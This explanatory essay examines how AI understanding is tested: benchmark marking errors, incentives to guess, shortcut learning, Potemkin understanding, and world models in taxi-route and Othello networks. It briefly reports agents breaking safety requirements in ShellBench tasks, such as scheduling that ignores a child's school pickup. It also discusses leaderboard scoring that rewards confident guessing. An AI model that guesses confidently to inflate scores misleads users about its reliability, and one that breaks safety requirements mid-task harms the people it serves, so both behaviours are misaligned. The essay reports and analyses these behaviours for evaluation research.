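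The update also included work that nobody can mark automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies' records of their own work also show lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam estimates that the 80 percent horizon on real tasks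 is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure himself and is arguing that the famous charts mislead people, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that experts who already know a project would often finish the same tasks sooner.

### Mistakes in the marking

Examiners make mistakes too. Suppose 3 percent of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A system that answered every question correctly would score 97 percent, and any system that scored higher would have to match some of the errors, perhaps because it had access to the key.

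Wrong marks are an even bigger problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's second condition. If a marker mistakes one sensible answer in 500 for a ridiculous one, a faultless system will appear to give about six ridiculous answers in 3,000 and will not pass. The examiner can easily correct this by having someone check the few answers marked ridiculous. Finding ridiculous answers that the marker accepted is much harder, because they could be anywhere among the other 2,994. To certify that fewer than one in a thousand of a system's answers are ridiculous, she needs marking that is wrong even less often.

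Marking is a particular concern when language models do it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) note that many benchmarks use models to judge answers, for example to decide whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same. They cite evidence that these models make mistakes even in mathematics and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

Instructions can also be at fault. Metavert describes cases that researchers documented in January 2026, in which agents lost marks for aiming at a score threshold they had been instructed to reach. METR also had to correct its own work in March 2026, when it fixed an error in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The fix changed its published horizons. Earlier, when it enlarged its set of tasks, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within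 the old confidence intervals. This was the right check to make, but the result is only mildly reassuring because the intervals were wide.

Sometimes a score depends on how the test is set up, even when the marking is sound. ShellBench is a set of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and bills, which researchers give to agents in different software environments. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in one environment, Pi, and 38.1 percent in another, Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi and worse in Claude Code. Treating either environment's score as a model's real score would be arbitrary. A company deciding what to install should look at the score for the environment it will use, while someone interested in what the model can do might reasonably prefer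 the higher score.

The researchers also ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. If its chance of success were the same on every task and run, it would need about a 79 percent chance on each run to pass all three runs on half of the tasks.

In about 10 percent of the attempts that generally produced the right result, the agent broke a safety requirement. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5 percent of cases. A parent might well call such a schedule ridiculous, even if it arranged everything else well. ShellBench scored safety separately, so its results don't show how these agents would do under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule. But an examiner who gave such schedules a 0 would fail the agents on this kind of task.

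Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models did not understand any nontrivial subject, although most could name countries' capitals well enough to pass. That conclusion applies to the models of the time, and newer ones would need to be tested separately.

### Credit for "I don't know"

Most examinations give 0 marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that admitting ignorance is never the best response under this kind of marking. For example, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 marks on average.

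Suppose two programs can each correctly answer 900 of 1,000 five-option multiple-choice questions without guessing. One leaves the other 100 blank, gets no credit for them, and scores 90 percent. The other guesses on those 100, gets about 20 right, and scores about 92 percent. The second program ranks higher, even though it gave about 80 wrong answers that a user can't tell from the right ones.

This is how developers usually test language models. Kalai and colleagues reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give none. It also argues that training can add to the problem by rewarding confident answers whether or not they are right. A developer who wants to rank high on a leaderboard therefore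 has a reason to train a model to guess.

One remedy is to deduct marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses k marks and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − (1 − p)k

on average. This is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a deduction of 3 marks, the system should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure, and with a deduction of 9, only when it is more than 90 percent sure. In the example with the two programs, even a deduction of half a mark would reverse the ranking, since the guesser's 80 wrong answers would cost it 40 marks and its lucky ones would gain it only 20.

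Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition discourages guessing in two ways. The examiner can give "I don't know" a mark above 0, and the limit on ridiculous answers penalises wild guesses even when guessing would raise the average mark. If only 5 of the second program's 80 wrong guesses were ridiculous, its rate of ridiculous answers would be 0.5 percent and it would fail. But the mark for "I don't know" must not be too high. If it were 0.7 on every question, a program that gave no other answer would reach the pass mark without ever giving a ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham remark that a subject in which "I don't know" usually earns a high mark will rarely be interesting.

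## High scores that fail on changed questions

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s, and a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then discovered that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that questioners, without realizing it, leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and lifted their heads a little when it reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they did.

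Hans, the horse, relied on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the test questions but has nothing to do with why it is right. Harder sums would not have exposed him, and even the thousands of random questions that Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend might not have, because the questioner would nearly always have known the answer. Pfungst had to use questioners who didn't know it.

### Word overlap

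Language models can pick up shortcuts from their training examples. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen looked for one in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The nurse left" follows from "The nurse and the judge left", but "The judge thanked the nurse" does not follow from "The nurse thanked the judge", even though both contain the same words. In the models' training examples, a sentence made up entirely of words from another usually did follow from it, so a model could do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

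McCoy and his colleagues wrote new pairs in which the overlap was always high but the second sentence followed from the first only half the time. They named the test HANS, after the horse. They tested models including BERT, a Google model that was then among the best. The models did well on ordinary pairs but very badly on pairs where the overlap was misleading.

An ordinary test would hardly reveal such a shortcut. Suppose it has 1,000 sentence pairs, the overlap is complete in 100 of them, and the second sentence follows from the first in 95 of those. A model that always answers "yes" when the overlap is complete gets only five of those 100 wrong. It would score zero on a test made up only of pairs like those five.

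Larger models helped only in part. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) tested four sizes of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on questions about short texts, such as which of two films came out earlier. They replaced "earlier" with "later", which should reverse the answer, and estimated which words in the text most influenced each model's choice. The larger models were more likely to rely on the relevant words in comparisons like this one, but not in questions about what a pronoun referred to. Even the larger models generalised poorly, which suggests that they had learned particular words rather than how comparison works. The results show that a high score can come from a shortcut, but all these models are tiny by present standards, so the results don't show that current models still use this one.

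### The Winograd sentences

In 2012 Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test that was supposed to rule out shortcuts. It uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

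Melanie Mitchell's Quanta Magazine article *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* describes how scores then rose. The winner of a 2016 competition got 58 percent of the sentences right, not much better than guessing. In 2020 OpenAI reported nearly 90 percent for its model GPT-3, and by 2021 the best models had reached about 97 percent on a widely used set of these sentences, roughly the same as people.

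Mitchell does not think this settled the matter, because many of the sentences allowed shortcuts. In her example, a sports car passed a mail truck because "it" was going faster. A model trained on a great deal of text will have learned to associate sports cars with speed, and it can choose the car without representing anything about overtaking. To exclude such sentences, researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence created WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences from which they had discarded any that a fairly simple program solved too easily. Models that had matched people on the old set scored much lower on the new one. But within two years, larger models with extra training on thousands of WinoGrande examples scored close to 90 percent, compared with about 94 percent for people.

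Even this result was less impressive than it looked, because the program had judged sentences one at a time and left some without their twins. In a follow-up study that used only complete pairs and gave credit only for getting both sentences right, models did much worse than people. Scoring by pairs helps detect shortcuts, since a model that always chooses the sports car gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. A model that gets 90 percent of the sentences in complete pairs right must get both right in at least 80 percent of pairs, because each mistake can spoil only one pair. If a model that scored 90 percent overall got a much lower share of pairs right than that, it must have done better on the sentences without twins.

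Mitchell concludes that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language can't gain that understanding. The Winograd results don't establish this, because they show only that the tests were easier than their designers intended. Testers discovered this by writing better questions, and a defender of the accuracy criterion can readily accept that.

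### Reading a clock face

Clocks are a good test for models that process pictures, because a tester can alter the dial or the hands without changing the question. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on computer-drawn clocks set to 150 random times. On ordinary dials, its answers were off by an average of just under 4 minutes. When the researchers distorted the dial like the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's paintings, the average error rose to 23 minutes. With thinner hands that ended in arrowheads, it was 62 minutes.

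GPT-4.1's errors on the altered clocks seem to come mainly from confusing the hands with one another, rather than from trouble seeing where they point. It confused the hands on 45 of the 144 altered clocks that the researchers could classify, and those 45 account for about 84 percent of the total error. The researchers also showed the model dials with a single hand and asked which minute mark it pointed to. The average error was a little over one minute mark (6.5 degrees with an ordinary hand and 8.1 degrees with an arrow).

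Fu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to identify the hands mainly by their thickness. That would be a shortcut, because the hour hand is whichever hand goes round once in twelve hours. Someone who understands how the hands move together can often tell them apart even if they look identical. If one points straight at the 6 and the other halfway between the 3 and the 4, the time must be half past three, because if the hand at the 6 were the hour hand, the minute hand would be at the 12.

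Most pictures of clocks on the internet show one of a few times, such as 10:10. A model that answered "10:10" to every such picture would score well for the same reason that the clock stopped at eight seemed right to an owner who looked at it only for the eight o'clock news. Training on more varied pictures helps, but it helps most with clocks the model can already read. After extra training on 300 images of each kind, GPT-4.1's average error fell by 85 percent on ordinary clocks, 43 percent on distorted dials and 22 percent on altered hands.

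Fu and colleagues say people would read the altered clocks easily, but they give no results for people. Alek Safar did test people for his benchmark, ClockBench, which has 180 clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals or mirrored dials. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, the five people he tested in 2025 read 89.1 percent of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3 percent. The people's median error was 3 minutes, and the best model's was an hour.

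Models have improved since then. An undated leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page puts Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL first with 39.4 percent, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50.1 percent for the top model. Part of this large, rapid gain seems to come from a change in scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 percent when ClockBench launched and 18.9 percent on the leaderboard. The first figure matches 19 correct answers out of the 143 clocks that showed a possible time, while the second matches 34 out of all 180, including 37 that showed impossible times. If the leaderboard does count all 180 clocks, a program that called every clock impossible would score 20.6 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

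When a model did read a clock correctly, it nearly always answered the follow-up questions correctly too. These required it to add or subtract a period of time, move a hand through an angle or convert the time to another zone. The evidence is thin, because even the best model at launch had read only about 19 clocks correctly, but it is what one would expect from a system trained mostly on text. These models could calculate with times but usually couldn't read them from a clock, and a single verdict on whether they understood time would hide that difference.

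### Defining a concept and using it

People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so a teacher who hears a good definition seldom checks. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa, Bec Weeks and Sendhil Mullainathan, examines whether the same inference works for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

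The argument begins with everything relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each of these items as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of items S such that, for every f in H,

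if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets the keystone items right must understand the concept. The set of keystone items can be small because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get all her haikus wrong in the same way.

Suppose that ten items are relevant to a concept, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible interpretations, only one of them correct. If people only ever hold the correct interpretation or one of three wrong ones, and each wrong one fails at least one of two particular questions, then a person who answers both questions correctly has understood the concept. But if a system might have any of the 1,024 interpretations, two correct answers still leave 256 possibilities, and 255 of those are wrong. Mancoridis and her colleagues call a system's understanding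 "potemkin" if the system gets every keystone item right (here, the two questions) but has the wrong interpretation.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that tests designed for people are valid for language models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This is slightly too strong. A model's misunderstandings could be quite unlike ours, and the test would still work if each one led to a wrong answer on at least one question. In practice, though, an examiner who doesn't know how a model misunderstands a concept can't choose questions to reveal it.

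The argument also makes the accuracy criterion harder to defend. A defender can treat the changed questions as more questions in the same domain, and rightly say that a model that fails them was never as accurate as its score suggested. But to draw conclusions about a whole domain from a few answers, she needs either a random sample of the domain or an assumption about how the candidate's mind works. Teachers can make that assumption about their students. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent on another such sample, but they doubt that it can do the other things a student with that score can do.

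The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary devices, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fit the concept, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

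The researchers doubled the published error rates for classifying examples so that random guessing would score 1. Their overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that models classified about 27.5 percent of examples wrongly. The table gives ordinary percentages throughout. Its last two columns show how often models contradicted themselves, on tests that also included two more OpenAI models.

| Model | Classified wrongly | Produced a wrong example | Edited wrongly | Disagreed about own example | Disagreed with own marking |
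|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5% | 33% |
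| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% | 31% |

A single correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding, even from a student. Mancoridis and her colleagues therefore tried a stricter standard, which also required correct answers to several classification questions. Models that met it did only modestly better on ten further questions.

Failure rates varied a lot by subject. Gemini-2.0 produced no correct examples in game theory, but 82 percent of its examples of psychological biases were correct. Claude-3.5 made no errors when producing or editing examples of the biases, but it misclassified about 31 percent of the examples it was given. The figures for producing and editing examples are rough because each rests on only about ten responses.

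The self-consistency tests were meant to show whether a model had a wrong but stable idea of a concept or no stable idea. In one test, each model judged five examples and five non-examples it had produced for each concept. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32 percent of cases, so it can't have been applying one stable misconception. The rate for o3-mini was only 1.5 percent.

The other test began with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. When a model got one right, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and later marked its own answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and mark those. Across the nine models, 31 percent of the marks were not what they should have been. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers must be third cousins, then marked its answer wrong.

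The researchers call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also accept a wrong answer that it gave by mistake. But this assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model might try to write a slightly wrong answer, write a correct one by accident, and then rightly mark it correct. It failed to make the answer wrong, but it may still understand what a third cousin is.

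Some of the other tasks also required more than understanding the concept. For Pareto optimality (a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing), a model had to fill a three-by-three table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. An economics student might understand the idea perfectly and still make a mistake. For the biases, the correct label for a Reddit post was the one that at least two of three psychologists chose, and people with good judgement can disagree about whether a worried boyfriend shows "naive cynicism". The researchers answer the worry about difficulty with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they picked those examples for that purpose and did not measure how often people fail.

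Still, difficulty is unlikely to explain everything. A person who had just explained an ABAB rhyme scheme would very rarely fill the gap with a word that obviously didn't rhyme. The exact rates are uncertain, but the study gives good evidence that a correct definition from these models was a much weaker sign of understanding than one from a student.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

A correct explanation of one's own actions may be better evidence of understanding than a correct definition. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) compared a model's actions with its explanations of them, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In one task the model tried to make programs run faster by adding instructions for the compiler, the software that translates source code for the machine. In the other it adjusted the settings used to train a small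 neural network to recognise images. Each time, it chose a change and explained why it should help. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if the result improved, and an explanation as successful if the measurement it mentioned changed as the model had predicted.

With the compiler, 72 percent of the actions succeeded but only 41 percent of the explanations did. With the neural network, 60 percent of the actions and 90 percent of the explanations succeeded. If each pair of figures covers the same attempts, at least 31 percent of the changes to the compiler worked without a successful explanation, and at least 30 percent of the changes to the network failed even though the explanation succeeded.

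In one compiler task, the model predicted that its change would help by reducing cache misses (when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory). The program ran faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In a task with the network, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix did not work, and the network's error on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

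Chacón Sartori compares the compiler results to the lucky true beliefs in Gettier's cases, and argues that understanding requires correct actions resulting from correct explanations. The comparison is good, but his compiler example is weak because the program became only 1.3 percent faster. The overall rates do not show whether an explanation guided an action. Finding out would require changing the explanation and checking whether the action changed. A system might also make a sound choice and only then produce a wrong explanation, much as a language model can describe carrying the 1 when it added two numbers in some other way.

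The results for the network are weaker evidence against understanding. As Chacón Sartori admits, doctors can diagnose diseases that they can't treat. He adds that a good doctor knows when she can't treat a disease, while the model's recommendations were just as confident whether or not the remedies were likely to work.

The exact numbers are doubtful for several reasons. A measurement can move as predicted by coincidence, or fail to move even though the explanation is right. Chacón Sartori favors explaining the reversal by how much the model could observe in each task, but the tasks also differ in many other ways. And in a further test of how much history to give the model on the compiler task, the average rate of successful actions never exceeded 33 percent. He doesn't explain the difference between this and the 72 percent in the main result. But his modest conclusion, that a fluent explanation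 is poor evidence that the system knows why its action worked, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### Fair comparison with people

An incompetent student can do well in an exam by cheating, and a competent one can do badly by panicking. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses these two cases to argue that both success and failure can be misleading about competence. Psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities, but researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction between performance and competence to discount successes.

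Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains how to make the comparison fair. When psychologists put on a puppet show for babies, the babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they had no idea that would happen. They drop them because they can't control their hands well. A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

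Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or designing different versions of a task to suit each. But comparisons often favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers may give people instructions and practice questions but test models without either. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. The Potemkin study is vulnerable to this objection because it did not test people, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy still commit it, for example by sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

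But any failure can be excused as a performance problem unless someone removes the supposed obstacle and tests again. One possible obstacle is having to answer at once, since people who write a rhyme usually try out several words first. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, yet it produced wrong examples 39 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o. For the clocks, Fu and colleagues' test with a single hand served much the same purpose as the puppet show, because it removed most of what makes a clock complicated. The model read the arrow nearly as well as the ordinary hand, so its trouble with altered clocks probably didn't come from failing to see where the hands pointed.

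A fair comparison with people also matters less to someone who only wants to rely on the system. If a model misreads half of all clocks, a nurse should not use it to record when she gave a patient a drug, even if the cause is superficial and engineers could fix it next month.

### Later models and partial understanding

The models in these studies are old, and newer ones have often done better on tests that earlier ones failed. What this shows depends on how they improved. If developers add thousands of clocks with arrow-shaped hands to the training data, a better score on those clocks is weak evidence that the model has learned how clocks work. Better scores on kinds of clock that nobody added would be much stronger evidence. Under Ray Choudhury and colleagues' definition of human-level competence, a system must perform the task correctly, rely mainly on information that a competent person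 would consider relevant, and keep doing so when the questions change in ways that wouldn't trouble such a person.

Improvement on one measure may also not carry over to another. In the Potemkin study, o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples, while GPT-4o did so about a third of the time. But o3-mini disagreed with its own marking more often than GPT-4o did, so either test alone would have given a misleading comparison of the two models.

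A model that fails on changed questions may still understand part of its subject. Teachers often talk of partial understanding, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat understanding in people as a matter of degree. Partial understanding seems to describe most of the cases here better than a complete lack of it. Clever Hans understood nothing about arithmetic, because his answers depended entirely on the questioner. But GPT-4.1 could read ordinary clocks set to random times, not only to 10:10, to within a few minutes, so it had learned something about how the hands show the time. Similarly, a model trained on taxi routes can know a good deal about Manhattan and still get lost at a detour.

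Calling a model's understanding partial can mislead us, because with people that description usually lets us predict what they will get right and wrong. A child who can multiply but gets lost in long division will probably manage short division and struggle with decimals, and her teacher knows roughly what to explain next. GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and recognise a word that broke it, but when it chose a word itself, it chose one that broke the scheme. People who can do the first two can usually choose a word that fits, so experience with students gives us little help in guessing what else GPT-4o would get wrong.

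## Manhattan routes and Othello moves: correct steps with and without a map

We could predict a system's errors more easily if we knew whether it had something like a map of its subject. Researchers call such a map a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and rules that the system uses to produce its answers. Nobody could write down the correct world model for medicine or literature, but city streets and board games are much easier to study because researchers have the real map or can work out where every piece stands.

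### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides from New York's public records. Using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, they wrote each ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north-west, east". They then trained neural networks of the kind used for language models to predict the next direction, without giving the networks the map.

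The researchers trained one network on 2.9 million rides that took the shortest route. They trained another on 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which they varied the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

On ordinary rides between pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in their training data, all three networks produced a legal route 96 to 99 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97 percent of cases. Nearly 100 percent of single turns were legal. A random choice among the eight compass directions would be legal only about 27 percent of the time, because an average intersection has about two streets leading out of it. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the taxi's current intersection from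 a network's internal activity. It was correct in more than 90 percent of cases.

### Connect 4 without looking at the board

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to show why a system can nearly always make legal moves without knowing the state of the game. Two players take turns dropping discs into a seven-column grid until it is full, ignoring lines of four. A move is illegal only if its column is already full.

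Suppose a program picks one of the seven columns at random each turn, ignoring earlier moves. With the usual six rows and every position equally likely, any given column is full in one position out of seven, so the program makes a legal move about 86 percent of the time. With 1,000 rows, that rises to 99.9 percent. The program still has no information about the board. It scores so high because the only illegal move it can make is to choose a full column, and columns are rarely full.

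Vafa and colleagues prove that a system with a perfect score, meaning that it is never wrong about which moves are legal after any possible sequence of moves, accepts exactly the games that the rules allow. They define recovering the world model as accepting exactly those games. Their definition concerns answers and not internal workings, so a complete lookup table like Block's would meet it. But the Connect 4 program shows that a system can come within a tenth of a percent of a perfect score without having learned anything about the position.

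### Two routes to one place, and two places that look alike

The remedy is to look further ahead than the next move. Imagine a small town with six intersections, where every street is two-way and there is no street between C and F:

```
A --- B --- C
|     |
D --- E --- F
```

A driver starting at A can reach E by going east and then south, or south and then east. Either way, the same continuations are possible from E, such as "north, east", which takes her to C. A system passes what Vafa and colleagues call the compression test if it allows the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "north, east" after only one of them, it is treating one intersection as two.

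The distinction test uses routes that end in different places. "East, east" leads to C, and "south, east, east" leads to F. The only legal turn at either place is west, so a system that treated C and F as the same place would still choose a legal next turn. The places differ in which second turn is possible: "west, south" works from C but not from F, and "west, north" works from F but not from C. A system passes if it allows each of these continuations only from the place where it is possible.

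A network gives every turn some probability, so the researchers counted a turn as allowed only if its probability was at least 1 percent. In the compression test, they generated 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if any turn in any of them fell below 1 percent after the other route. The distinction test measures recall, the share of real differences between two places that the network reproduces, and precision, the share of the network's differences that are real.

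The table gives the results as percentages. Its last three columns show how many rides were legal from start to finish when the researchers forced the networks to make detours.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 |
| Noisy shortest | 5 | 37 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 |
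| Random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The network trained on random walks told different places apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. It passed every time when the researchers looked only one turn ahead.

### Detours

At each turn in the detour experiment, there was a fixed chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with another legal turn picked at random. The network then had to continue from there. A 1 percent chance of replacement reduced the shortest-route network's share of legal rides from 99 to 69 percent.

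That drop is worse than it sounds. The network's training rides averaged about 38 turns, and with a 1 percent chance at each turn, only about 32 percent of such rides would include any detour at all. Since the share of legal rides fell by 30 percentage points, a single unexpected turn must have ruined nearly every ride in which it happened. (The published figures have a standard error of about five points, so this is only approximate.)

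The researchers closed no streets in the experiment, although MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* says they closed some, and Quanta Magazine says they blocked 1 percent. If they had closed streets, even a driver with a perfect map of the old ones would have gone wrong until someone told her about the closures. Because the streets stayed the same, anyone who had the map and knew where she was could have found a new route. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against a usable map than the popular accounts suggest.

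The random-walk network did much better. Even when the researchers forced three out of four turns, 74 percent of its rides were legal. That fell to 51 percent when they always forced the legal turn that the network rated least likely. This makes sense, because random walks are full of wrong turns, and a network trained only on shortest routes gets no examples of how to recover from one.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added an imaginary street only when a network made a turn that no real street allowed. Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few slips could have caused this, they took correct routes, added random errors to the same proportion as the network had got wrong, and drew the map again.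 That map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the city's streets.

### Reading a board inside a network

All these tests use only a network's output. An earlier experiment looked inside a network, and *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes that experiment and a follow-up as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models can develop world models.

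Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change discs far from where it is played, so nobody can tell which moves are legal from the last move alone.

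Othello-GPT is a network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", and nothing about the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Another version, trained on about 112,000 games between expert players, predicted an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time.

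Memorization could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another version without any games that began with a particular one of the four, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, or roughly one per board. For the network trained on expert games, the best probe misclassified about 9.4 percent, or six per board.

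### Why an intervention proves more than a probe

Beckmann and Queloz retell this experiment as a story. Someone is playing Othello at home and hears a bird outside calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. She finds two kinds of seeds by the window, arranged in a grid that matches the position on her board. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bird is using the seeds to keep track of the game. To test it, she could swap one seed for the other kind and listen for whether the calls change to match.

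A probe is trained to read the Othello board from a network's internal activity. But the list of moves already determines the position, so a powerful enough probe might compute the board from the moves even if the network hasn't. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained network with random settings. The probes still got about 75 percent of squares right, so the trained network's 98 percent should be compared with 75 percent rather than zero.

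Another weakness is that a network may contain information that it doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) gives an example. The researchers trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, including one with a single layer instead of eight. A probe could read the board from that layer about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. But when the researchers changed the board inside the one-layer network, its moves did not change to match, although they did in a four-layer network.

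Li and colleagues intervened on Othello-GPT by adjusting its internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting an error for each illegal move included and each legal move missing. The average across 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect on the network's choices.

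They repeated this test with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged only 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. This is their most convincing result because none of these positions could have appeared in training, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the altered board.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues needed a probe that was itself a small neural network, because a simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums of the model's activity, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong. That left some doubt about how much of the board state the better probe was computing itself rather than reading from the model.

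*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the simple probe had failed because it was trained to detect the wrong labels. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so every disc switches label after each turn. When Nanda and colleagues trained a simple probe to detect "mine" and "yours", it got up to 99.6 percent of squares right. They could also change the network's representation of a disc by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activity. This worked as well as Li and colleagues' more complicated method, with 0.10 errors on average.

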